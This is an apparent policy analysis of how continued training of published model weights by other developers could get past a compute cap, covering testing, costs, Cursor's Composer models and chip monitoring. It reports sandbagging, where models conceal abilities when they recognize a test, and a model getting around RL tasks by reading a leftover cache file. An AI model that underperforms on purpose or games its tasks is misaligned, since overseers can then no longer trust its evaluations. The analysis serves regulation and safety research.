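In 2025, O'Brien and other researchers filtered material on biological threats out of a model's training data, then tested this safeguard by training the model further to try to restore the knowledge. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute that the original training did. The model resisted thousands of steps of the further training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights, but it could still answer questions on the subject when given the relevant documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues caution that thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

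B's plan is much larger and would cost about $35 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate of compute prices. A could not lawfully test for it in full, because adding 5×10^25 FLOP to its own model would create a model above the cap. Even if the law exempted tests, A would then have the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent.

A could instead extrapolate from its own training. B would multiply the compute used to train the model by about 1.5, the same increase as between about 6.2×10^25 FLOP and the end of A's run. A could test a checkpoint saved at 6.2×10^25 FLOP against the finished model and assume that B would achieve a similar gain. In the scaling relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, multiplying the compute by the same factor always lowers test loss by the same percentage. The estimate would be wrong if a new ability appeared suddenly or if B trained the model on something that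 A had left out.

A also needs to know how much compute others may add in total, because C could continue training B's model and D could continue training C's. A modification limit would set that amount. Suppose the regulator forbids abilities that models typically reach at 1.2×10^26 FLOP. If later developers together could add at most 15 percent to A's compute, no version would be trained with more than about 1.09×10^26 FLOP, and A could release its weights. If B could add its full 5×10^25 FLOP, the total would exceed 1.2×10^26 and A could not release them. Without a limit, A might have to withhold a safe model because someone with enough money could train it until it gained the forbidden abilities.

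### While B trains

During B's run, the regulator can test the actual model before anyone publishes it. Suppose B has to submit a checkpoint after every 5×10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand H100s would produce one about every six days, or ten over the whole run. If testing took two weeks and B kept training, B would have added more than 10^25 FLOP before the result arrived. If B stopped for each test instead, a two-month run would take more than six months. The regulator could let B keep training during tests if it set the trigger low enough to allow for the delay.

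An unfinished model can also look weaker than it is, because its developer has not yet fine-tuned it. Heim and Koessler recommend including fine-tuning and similar improvements in a thorough test. If this work took 1 percent of the compute behind each checkpoint, ten rounds of testing would add about a quarter to B's computing bill.

Erben and colleagues describe another check: developers predict their test results before training. A developer that predicted badly could face stricter requirements. B might predict fairly well at first, since it could study A's model before training it further, but its predictions would become less reliable as its version became more different from A's.

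All of this requires the regulator to know that B is training. Nobody can see a model's abilities from outside a data center, but a cluster of ten thousand chips is hard to hide. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers and keeping a register of large clusters. They concede that a determined developer could divide its work among several cloud companies, and that about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe. A capability rule would probably also need a compute threshold, so that B would know when it had to report.

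### After B publishes

Once B has published its model, anyone can test it without B's cooperation, but no regulator can recall the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

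A trigger at this stage would still have some value. The regulator could fine B, order websites to stop hosting the model, warn the people who would have to defend against it, and forbid others from training it further on a large scale. The threat of a fine might also persuade B to test its model before publishing, if B had enough money at stake and was within the regulator's jurisdiction.

The regulator would have much more control if B kept the weights on its own servers, as Cursor did with Composer 2. It could then order B to withdraw the model or restrict access while B fixed it. A late trigger therefore works better against companies that sell access than against those that publish their weights.

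### How tests can go wrong

A test can wrongly flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Heim and Koessler expect that many dangerous models could pass, because it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. A model may fail a task only because of how the tester asked, since small changes in wording can produce very different answers.

The risk that a dangerous model passes testing grows with the number of developers who continue training the released model. If a test misses a dangerous ability one time in ten, and ten developers each build a model that has it, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will pass. This assumes the errors are independent. If all ten tests miss the ability for the same reason, all ten models may pass.

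A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to make their models look weak. B could train its model to do badly on known tests, choose easy tests if the law allowed, or submit a different version from the one it planned to release. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model might also underperform without its developer intending it, if it can recognize a test and its training has led it to conceal an ability. Heim and Koessler cite 2024 research on both possibilities. Repeating the same test would not reveal the underperformance in either case.

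Having the weights makes sandbagging easier to detect. A tester can train the model briefly on the skill in question and see whether its score jumps. A jump would not prove that the model had been hiding the skill, because the model might have learned it quickly during that training. But the jump is worrying either way if the regulator's concern is what the next developer to continue training the model could do with it. With published weights, the regulator can also confirm that the file it tested is the one people are downloading.

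### Who tests a model that strangers trained

A knows its own model well but has no access to B's until B publishes it. B has access, but it wants its model to pass and may have no testing staff. Heim and Koessler warned in 2024 that regulators might lack the expertise to check a developer's results, and that there was no mature industry of independent testers.

The EU has since recruited 60 independent experts, who advise on evaluation methods and can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. After an alert, the Commission assesses the matter and decides what to do, according to its *Article 90* summary. The alert does not itself classify the model. If the weights were already published, people would go on downloading and copying them while the Commission decided.

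The number of modified models also makes testing difficult. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody has a good way to test thousands of them, and that Hugging Face struggles even to find models that break its own rules. Adding deliberate further training to each test would make it much more expensive. There is also no standard procedure, so results from different testers are hard to compare.

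A regulator could require full tests only from developers that add more than, say, 1 percent of the original model's compute. That would cover B and a few others and exempt most of the tens of thousands of modified models online. It would also exempt someone who used little compute to train a model in one dangerous skill, a case that a capability trigger was supposed to catch. For exempt models, the regulator would have to rely on spot checks and on outside researchers who download them and report what they find.

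## Whether continued training matches a single longer run

The tactic is only worth using if B's compute improves A's finished model roughly as much as it would have in a single longer run. B may waste part of its compute because it is taking over another company's model. If it wasted nearly all of it, nobody would gain much by continuing to train a model that A published at 95 percent of the cap. The estimate that B would cut the model's test loss by 6 percent assumes no waste.

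### The gain from adding compute

B's 5×10^25 FLOP raises total compute to 1.53 times A's. Under the scaling relation that Pistillo and Villalobos use, this lowers the loss to about 0.94 times A's (1.53^−0.15).

| B adds | Lineage total | Loss compared with A's model | Loss compared with one lawful run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^24 | 10^26 | 0.8% lower | the same |
| 1.43×10^25 (15% of A's compute) | 1.09×10^26 | 2.1% lower | 1.3% lower |
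| 5×10^25 | 1.45×10^26 | 6.1% lower | 5.4% lower |
| 9.5×10^25 | 1.9×10^26 | 9.9% lower | 9.2% lower |

B gains almost nothing by training A's model only up to the cap or just past it. An improvement of 0.8 percent is smaller than the random variation in the Chinchilla data, so nobody could be sure it was real. B benefits only if it adds a lot of training, which requires a large budget.

If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a developer working alone within the cap could match B's model about four months later. If C then added 9×10^25 FLOP, bringing the lineage's total to 2.35×10^26 FLOP, the lead would grow to about nine months. MIRI thinks methods have recently improved much faster than threefold a year, which would shorten these leads, but its proposed limits on AI research would lengthen them.

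B can waste much of its compute and still beat the best lawful single run. Suppose only a fraction e of B's compute is as useful as it would have been in one long run. B's model is then equivalent to a single run of 9.5×10^25 + e × 5×10^25 FLOP. If e is 50 percent, the total is 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and B's loss is 3.4 percent below A's. B matches the best lawful single run when e is 10 percent. To beat that run by 2 percent, the smallest difference that Pistillo and Villalobos treat as detectable, e must be about 39 percent.

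### How far to trust the estimate

The exponent comes from one 2022 study. B's loss would be 4.1 percent below A's if the exponent were 0.10, and 8.1 percent below if it were 0.20. The Chinchilla paper's own formula also has a floor, the loss that training can't remove because text is partly unpredictable. If the exponent describes only the loss above the floor, that part would be 6 percent lower for B than for A, and the total would differ by much less. A 2 percent fall in total loss would then take far more than 15 percent extra compute, which would also weaken the argument for the 15 percent limit.

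MIRI points out that scaling laws assume fixed methods and fixed data quality. B will have different data from A and perhaps better methods, so its result could be better or worse than the estimate. Loss is also an indirect measure of ability. Someone would have to show that lower loss goes with higher scores on a test and that the test resembles real work, which MIRI regards as notoriously difficult. Finally, scaling laws describe pre-training. MIRI considers the effect of compute spent on later stages much less certain, and B may well spend most of its compute there.

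### What B takes over with the weights

A company that extended its own run would still have everything it used the first time, whereas B usually gets only the weights and perhaps a technical report.

B probably lacks the running averages kept by the optimizer, the program that decides how far to move each weight at each step. Common optimizers such as Adam keep two of these averages for every weight, based on the adjustments computed from earlier data, and developers rarely publish them. Without them, B's first steps are badly scaled and can damage the model, so B has to begin with very small steps while the averages build up again. At the usual settings the averages mostly reflect roughly the last thousand steps, so B loses little if its run lasts for many thousands.

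The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is more of a problem. Developers usually keep it high for most of a run and lower it toward the end, which noticeably reduces the model's loss. A's published weights come from the end of that process. For the model to learn much from new data, B has to raise the rate again, which makes the model worse for a while, and then lower it a second time, whereas one long run would lower it only once. A could spare B some of this by publishing a copy of the model saved before A lowered the rate, along with the optimizer's averages.

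B also needs data. By the European Commission's formula, a model with a trillion parameters trained with 9.5×10^25 FLOP was trained on about 16 trillion tokens, and B would have to find about 8 trillion more. A has presumably already used the best public text. If A keeps its data secret, B can't tell which pages the model has seen, and the model learns less from a page the second time. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes large models as able to absorb almost any useful data, and asks whether that data is running out, since nobody is producing another internet. B's best chance may be data that A never had, such as records from its own product.

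The model's size is also fixed. Pistillo and Villalobos note that developers usually increase the amount of data in proportion to the number of parameters. By that practice, a single run of 1.45×10^26 FLOP would train a model about 24 percent larger than A's on about 24 percent more text. B has to use all its compute to train a model of the original size on more text. The mismatch is probably minor for B, but it grows with each continuation. If C continued training to 2.35×10^26 FLOP in total, the ideal model would be 57 percent larger than A's.

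Finally, A may have tuned its weights for conversation. More pre-training on ordinary text undoes some of that tuning, so B would have to repeat it unless A also published the untuned version. Repeating it would typically take at most about 2 percent of B's budget.

### Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5

Public evidence on how much these losses matter in practice comes mainly from Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses only 32 billion for any one token. Cursor also considered the open models GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared the candidates' knowledge of code and their ability to keep track of many edits to one file. It also considered how fast and cheaply it could run each one, because a developer that continues training a model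 has to keep the model's size.

Cursor first continued the pre-training on data that was mostly code. Throughout this stage, the model's loss on Cursor's own code fell log-linearly, so any harm from the handover didn't prevent steady improvement. But Cursor reports the loss only on code, so the loss on other kinds of text may have fallen less or even risen.

Cursor then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a close copy of the environment its customers use. In a post quoted by Dataconomy, Cursor executive Lee Robinson attributed the large difference between the two models' scores to the added compute, which was about three times the amount used to train Kimi. Neither company appears to have published a total in FLOP.

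| Test | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's largest gain is on CursorBench, the least independent test, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions and ran in the environment where it had trained the model. Composer 2 also gains substantially on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test mainly of fixing isolated bugs, it barely beats the score that Moonshot reported for the base model.

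Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the company built its next model from the same Kimi weights and trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Cursor put 85 percent of the compute budget into its own training. If Cursor counted both shares in the same way, the compute for its own training grew from three times the base model's to almost six times. The score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose to 79.8.

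These results are good evidence that outsiders can substantially improve a strong open model. They don't show that continued training matches a single longer run, because nobody trained Kimi's design from the start with four times the compute and the same data. Cursor's partnership also gave it access to Kimi on a hosted training platform run by Fireworks AI, which other outsiders might not have.

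Cursor added about three times its base model's compute, while B adds only about half of A's. No company could lawfully add three times A's compute, because that would be 2.85×10^26 FLOP. A company that wanted to copy Cursor under the cap could add 9.5×10^25 FLOP to a base of about 3.2×10^25, which is far below the cap, and finish at about 1.27×10^26. If Cursor's approach is typical, many ordinary open models would put the cap at risk, and the size of the addition would matter more than whether the base stopped at 95 percent of the cap. Thomson Reuters' continuation of Alibaba's model was too small to test this.

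### Reinforcement learning or more pre-training

B could put its 5×10^25 FLOP into more pre-training, reinforcement learning, or both. Cursor tested how the two interact on a much smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It continued the pre-training with three different amounts of compute, fine-tuned each version a little, and then ran identical reinforcement learning on all three. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. This suggests that extra pre-training makes later reinforcement learning more productive, though the test covered only three versions of one small model. eWeek reports that Cursor also credited continued pre-training for Composer 2's gains over Composer 1.5.

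Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds much ability, arguing that it mostly teaches a model to choose reliably among solutions it could already find. If they are right, training should raise a model's average score but not the share of tasks it solves at least once in many attempts. Cursor found that both rose during its run, but it measured them on programming tasks, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

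Reinforcement learning also needs a steady supply of tasks that the model can't yet do and that a computer can grade. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. In one method, Cursor has the model remove a feature from a working program, then sets the task of restoring it and uses the program's own tests to check the result. The model sometimes got around these tasks, once by recovering the details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. Finding and fixing such problems takes staff time as well as compute.

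Broader evidence is indirect. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index of AI capabilities. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models trained without it. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models appeared, and describes the match with the new methods as rough. Developers were also using more compute overall, so a faster rise per year doesn't mean more capability per FLOP.

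On this evidence, reinforcement learning probably gives B more per FLOP in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as programming, at least until suitable tasks run out. It is unknown whether this is also true for general ability. The comparison also depends on whether a regulator counts the compute a model uses to generate its attempts.

This affects the risk as well as B's profits, because success at breaking into computer systems is also easy to check. The 6 percent estimate could therefore badly understate how much B can improve that one dangerous ability, even if it is about right for the model as a whole.

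### Making the model larger

A continuer can get around the model's fixed size through model expansion, which involves copying the existing weights into part of a larger model, adding new weights around them and continuing training. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

The experiments behind that range are small and old. In one, researchers started from models half the final size and saved 45 percent on BERT-Base and 22 percent on GPT2-Medium, two language models from 2018 and 2019 with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. Another saved 39 percent on BERT-Base and 60 percent on a small GPT model. This second experiment also produced the 76 percent figure, on a model that classifies images. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments behind their estimates were not specifically designed to measure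 savings.

Taken at face value, most of the range would not help B. With a saving of 50 percent, B's 5×10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to 10^26 FLOP of training from scratch, which any developer may lawfully use. With a saving of 20 percent, it would be equivalent to 6.25×10^25, and B would end up with a weaker model than the one it had downloaded. B would do much better than the cap allows only at the top of the range, where its compute would be equivalent to about 2.1×10^26 FLOP.

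That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because A's model has had far more training, relative to B's goal, than the starting models in some of these experiments. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, training the small model took only 1 percent of the total compute but cut the compute needed to train the larger one by about half. A starting model trained with two-thirds of the planned compute should save more. Nobody seems to have published a test with a model close to A's size. B would need to enlarge A's model by only about a quarter, rather than double it.

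Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for these savings by lowering the American threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 5×10^25 when a developer uses expansion, or even to 2×10^25 as a precaution. Choosing between those two numbers is close to a guess because the evidence is so thin.

### Training a new model with A's help

B could instead start a new model of any size and design, and use A's model as a teacher. Besides distillation, B could use kickstarting, in which the new model learns from the teacher at first and may later surpass it. "Reincarnation" methods reuse an earlier reinforcement-learning agent to train a new one quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten.

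Their figure combines several kinds of evidence. Some of it concerns size. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher BERT, but a small student is not necessarily as good as its teacher, so this doesn't establish a saving at equal ability. In language-model experiments that did compare performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than ordinary ones, a saving of 2.5 times. A saving of almost ten times comes from kickstarted agents, which were trained by reinforcement learning and were not large language models. Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

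B can download A's model for free, so its aim is to surpass it. If the saving of 2 to 5 times carried over to language models, B's 5×10^25 FLOP would be worth between 10^26 and 2.5×10^26 from scratch. The low end of that range only equals the cap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* is also skeptical that imitation can put a laboratory in the lead. It treats training on rivals' outputs mainly as a way for a laboratory with little compute to catch up, though catching up may make it easier to overtake later. Such a laboratory's only chance of getting ahead directly is to develop better algorithms and data faster than richer laboratories do.

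Starting from A's weights looks like a better choice than distillation for a continuer with 5×10^25 FLOP. Distillation is most useful where the law counts A's compute against anyone who uses the weights.

### Reusing models again and again

In 2023, it was reasonable to dismiss this question. Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) examined what happens when developers build each new model on the last one, comparing the compute they use with the compute they would need to reach the same performance from scratch. If each run uses r times as much compute as the one before, and reuse loses nothing, the advantage approaches r/(r − 1). Compute was then growing 4.2 times a year, which made the advantage only a factor of 1.3 because the old runs were so small compared with the new ones.

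That conclusion depended on growth in compute, which a cap removes. The same analysis gives an advantage of about 4 when compute grows by only 1.3 times a year. Under a fixed cap, r is 1 and the formula puts no upper limit on the advantage, because ten equal runs in a row add up to ten runs' worth of compute. Losses at each handover would limit it. If a fraction α of the accumulated value survives each handover, the advantage approaches 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if half survives and 10 if 90 percent does.

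Better methods make reuse less useful because they make old compute worth less. If methods improve threefold a year and there is one handover a year, the advantage falls back to 1.5. With a handover every four months, roughly the time ten thousand H100s need for a run just below the cap, it would be about 3.3. Reused weights also keep their old design, so a developer who continues training them may get only part of the benefit of newer methods. For that reason, Matthew Barnett, who wrote the 2023 analysis, expected developers to reuse weights for only a few rounds, if at all.

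Cursor's choices fit both parts of this. It built on Kimi's weights twice, and is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times more total compute. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, and Cursor says it now has access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. With that much compute, training from scratch was a better option than continuing from the old weights. Under a cap, a company in Cursor's position could not lawfully use ten times more compute, so continuing to train someone else's model would be one of the few ways to get a better one.

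### An experiment that could settle it

No published study seems to compare a handover with a single run that uses the same total compute. A research group could do this at a thousandth of the example's scale. It would train a base model with 10^23 FLOP, tune it for conversation, and have several teams each continue training it with 5.3×10^22 FLOP, the same proportion that B adds in the example.

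| Version | What the second team gets or does |
|---|---|
| Weights only | finished weights, with its own new data |
| Full handover | also the optimizer's averages, a copy saved before the learning rate fell, and a list of the data |
| Expansion | enlarges the model by about a quarter before training |
| Reinforcement learning | spends all its compute on tasks with checkable answers |
| New model | starts from random weights, as a control |

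The group would also need single runs for comparison, for instance at 1.1, 1.3 and 1.53×10^23 FLOP, each with a model of suitable size. It could then see which single run each continued model resembles, both in loss on ordinary text and on a range of tests that neither team had trained for. If the weights-only model performed like the run of 1.1×10^23, the second team's compute would have been about a fifth as useful as in one run, and B in the example would take A's model only slightly past the cap. If it performed like the run of 1.53×10^23, a law that ignored A's compute would let the two companies build nearly the same model that it forbids one company to build.

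Running the whole experiment three times, to average out random variation, would take about 2.3×10^24 FLOP. At MIRI's estimate of training costs, that might cost a little over $2 million, plus salaries. If loss varied by about 1 percent between runs, three repeats could detect a handover that wasted half the second team's compute, but not one that wasted a fifth. Scale is a harder problem, because results from small models might not hold for a model trained with a thousand times more compute. The group would therefore have to repeat at least the weights-only comparison at 10^24 FLOP to see whether the waste grew or shrank.

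## Who would pay for the continued training and how they would coordinate

Someone has to pay for B's 5×10^25 FLOP and find the chips. At an H100's rated speed, B would need about 14 million chip-hours. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If B's chips average 40 percent of full speed, B needs about 35 million chip-hours, and ten thousand H100s would take almost five months. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent in their cost estimates.

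### What B's training would cost

In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals put the price of one H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53.

| Average speed | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the rated speed | 14 million | $38 million | $50 million |
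| 40% of the rated speed | 35 million | $96 million | $124 million |

A realistic bill is therefore about $100 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. That is nearly three times the $35 million calculated from Heim and Koessler's older prices.

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but H100 rental prices rose 35 percent between January and October, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush to rent chips from cloud companies. A continuer that wanted ten thousand H100s at short notice might have to wait or buy its own. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen at about $500,000 in 2025, so ten thousand would cost more than $300 million, although the continuer could reuse them.

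B still saves money by starting from A's weights. At $2.74 per GPU-hour and 40 percent of full speed, a single lawful run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $192 million. B would pay half as much and could get a stronger model, because A has already spent about $183 million training the weights that B downloads.

A group with few chips can't make up for the shortage by training for longer. Sixteen H100s would need about a century at full speed to finish the continued training. Even a year is slow, because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then a year from now a lawful run of 10^26 FLOP would match one that takes 3×10^26 today, about twice the total compute used to train B's model. To finish within two months at 40 percent of full speed, B would need about 24,000 chips.

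### Four possible continuers

| | Money | Chips | Skill | Motive | How a regulator could find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate of A | from A or its investors | A's own, or rented | A's staff, data and working files | a model stronger than A may build alone | contracts and company records |
| Rival firm | revenue or investors | owned or rented | high | a better product at half the cost | chip contracts, or the product itself |
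| State | small next to a national budget | varies widely | varies widely | independence, defense | hard if the state is foreign or wants secrecy |
| Loose public group | donations | few | some experts, little management | open access, research | easy, because it recruits in public |

An affiliate of A is best able to continue the training. It can prepare before the release and use A's data, and it avoids most of the losses that an unrelated company suffers when taking over another company's model. But once A publishes the weights, every competitor can download them. A and its affiliate would spend about $279 million in total, while a rival could continue training from the published weights for $96 million. Any lead over that rival would depend on the affiliate's head start and on whatever A had kept private.

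A and its affiliate would therefore rather transfer the weights privately, unless the law exempted published weights, in which case they would have to hide their connection.

A rival firm has the clearest commercial motive, because it can keep its improved version private and sell access to it. Rivals here include A's customers, such as software companies that want a better model for their own product. Cursor, which built its Composer models on Kimi K2.5, is the best evidence that such companies will pay. Cursor added about 1.7×10^25 FLOP for Composer 2.5, a third of B's addition, based on the rough estimate of Kimi's training compute below. That would cost around $30 million at October's H100 prices, though Cursor may have paid much more or less.

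Rivals can probably get the chips they need to continue the training. Most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI work, according to Epoch AI, although the leading laboratories' share may grow a lot within a few years. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, but can devote a larger share of it to training because China began adopting AI later.

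Today's leading companies have little reason to continue training other developers' open models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Under a cap, A's weights might be the best starting point even for closed developers. More companies might therefore continue a model that A released at 95 percent of the cap than current behavior suggests.

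A state could easily afford $100 million but might not have enough chips ready. South Korea's government supports A.X K2 through its "Sovereign AI foundation model" project. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers planned its pre-training around 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. Even if each B200 matched five H100s running at full speed, the run would total about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, less than a third of B's addition. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may also prefer to train its own model, as South Korea is doing, rather than continue somebody else's.

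If only the United States had a cap, a company or ministry abroad could legally continue training A's model. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With A's weights, that company would start from the best model that American law allowed.

A loose public group would struggle most. To raise $96 million, it would need 100,000 donors giving almost $1,000 each. It would also have to agree on the data, decide who controls the training, and keep the chips running for months. Thomson Reuters paid less than $450,000 for its final run on Alibaba's model, less than half a percent of B's bill. Volunteers can afford many projects of that size, but these usually add too little compute to matter for a cap.

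### What the releaser gets back

Publishing the weights ends A's exclusive control of a model that cost it about $183 million in compute. If B keeps the improved version on its own servers, A can't use it. If B publishes it, A can download it, but so can A's competitors. Continued training by others therefore does little for A, unless A mainly wants stronger open models to exist or to weaken competitors that sell closed ones.

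A could use its license to get credit or revenue from B. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under a license that required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit the model, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Its terms for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are stricter. Companies can use K3 internally for free but need a deal with Moonshot to sell it as a service, according to Interconnected. A similar license might earn A a share of B's revenue, but B could lose the exemption for free weights as a result.

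Moonshot had practical reasons to publish K3. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that publishing the weights lets a company reach users through hardware that other firms paid for. The developer can still sell subscriptions and access through its own service. Chan says American export controls make this more attractive to Chinese developers by limiting their supply of advanced chips.

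Market share is another reason. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. Governments can also have political reasons. President Xi Jinping has publicly called for openness and sharing in AI.

All of these reasons depend on people using the model, not on anyone training it further. Under a compute cap, a developer could use outsiders' unused training allowance much as Moonshot uses outsiders' hardware, but no developer seems to have publicly given that as a reason to publish.

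The developers best able to train a model up to a compute cap are also among the least likely to release its weights. Scientific American notes that OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but reserve their most capable systems for services they control. A cap could weaken this pattern. If several companies had equally strong legal models, each would earn less from keeping its own private, and one that was losing customers might release its weights to take business from the others.

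### How large the biggest open releases are

The table compares the training compute of some large open-weight models with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the example's cap of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI compiled the first four figures in about mid-2025. The two Kimi figures are rough calculations from published details.

| Open-weight model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
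|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8×10^25 | 380% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1×10^25 | 210% | 21% |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 1.8×10^25 | 180% | 18% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9×10^24 | 79% | 8% |
| Kimi K2, pre-training only | 3×10^24 | 30% | 3% |
| Kimi K3, pre-training only | 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 | 100–320% | 10–32% |

Moonshot's report on the older model, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives the two numbers needed for an estimate. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Researchers usually estimate six operations per active parameter per token, as *Dion3* (2026) does for a later Kimi model:

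6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3×10^24 FLOP

Counting all of K2's trillion parameters would give 9.3×10^25 FLOP, making it look as though Moonshot had stopped just below 10^26. A cap that used this formula would have to specify that only active parameters count.

The figure for K3 is much less certain. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls K3 the largest open-weight release to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts the number active for each token at about 104 billion but gives no figure for training compute. If Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, pre-training took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP. If it used as many tokens per active parameter as for K2, pre-training took about 3.2×10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as for K2.

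The largest open releases with known training compute are therefore well over the EU's threshold but below 40 percent of the example's cap. Closed models passed 10^26 FLOP some time ago. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26.

No developer is publicly known to have deliberately stopped training just below a compute threshold. Epoch AI describes Llama-3 70B as just under the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Qwen-2.5 72B is not far below it. But Meta also released Llama 3.1-405B, which used almost four times the threshold, and this suggests that Meta was not trying to stay below it.

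Outsiders would find it difficult to tell that a developer had deliberately stopped training just below the cap. Epoch AI lists 22 models that it believes used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it can't confidently rule out that they used more. Its estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so an open model that used 9.5×10^24 FLOP could easily look like one that used 4.3×10^24 or 2.1×10^25.

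Continued training may already have taken a model lineage past 10^25 FLOP without any developer stopping near that threshold. Digital Applied gives the same number of training tokens for Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot gave for K2, which puts K2.5 at about 3×10^24 FLOP. K2.5 was the base for Cursor's Composer 2 and accounted for about a quarter of its compute, so Composer 2's total would be around 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The total for Composer 2.5 would be about 2×10^25. These totals depend on what Cursor and Moonshot each counted, so they could be well off.

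### What changes when someone monitors the chips

To enforce the draft treaty's limit of sixteen H100s per unmonitored cluster, governments would find existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones as they left the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and would start by checking whether they were running existing models or training new ones.

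B's ten thousand chips are more than 600 times that limit, so the inspectors would see its training run whether the law counted 5×10^25 FLOP or 1.45×10^26, and whether B was A's subsidiary or unrelated to A. They could also ask for the run's starting weights, so it would be hard for B to hide that it was using A's model.

People who adapt open models on a small scale would mostly be unaffected. Most fine-tuning needs less compute than sixteen H100s can perform in a year at full speed, which is about 5×10^23 FLOP, or half a percent of the compute in A's run.

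An evader could in principle hide a large training run by spreading it over many small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that they would be very unlikely to keep it secret. MIRI also added a limit on chip memory to its draft and estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of such an operation.

Inspectors who detect the training can stop it only if it is illegal. Under the draft treaty, B's run would be far over the limit for further training, and the inspectors would stop it. Under a national cap that exempted published weights, they would have no legal grounds to stop someone unconnected to A from training A's model to 1.45×10^26 FLOP.

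If a regulator has only reporting laws, it depends on B to come forward. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, providers should know early that they will reach the threshold, because they have to plan large training runs and allocate compute in advance. That is reasonable for a company that accepts that the rule covers it, but B could decide that A's compute doesn't count and that it has nothing to report.

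| | Monitored chips | Reporting laws only |
|---|---|---|
| When the regulator learns of B's run | before or soon after it starts | when B reports it, or when the model appears |
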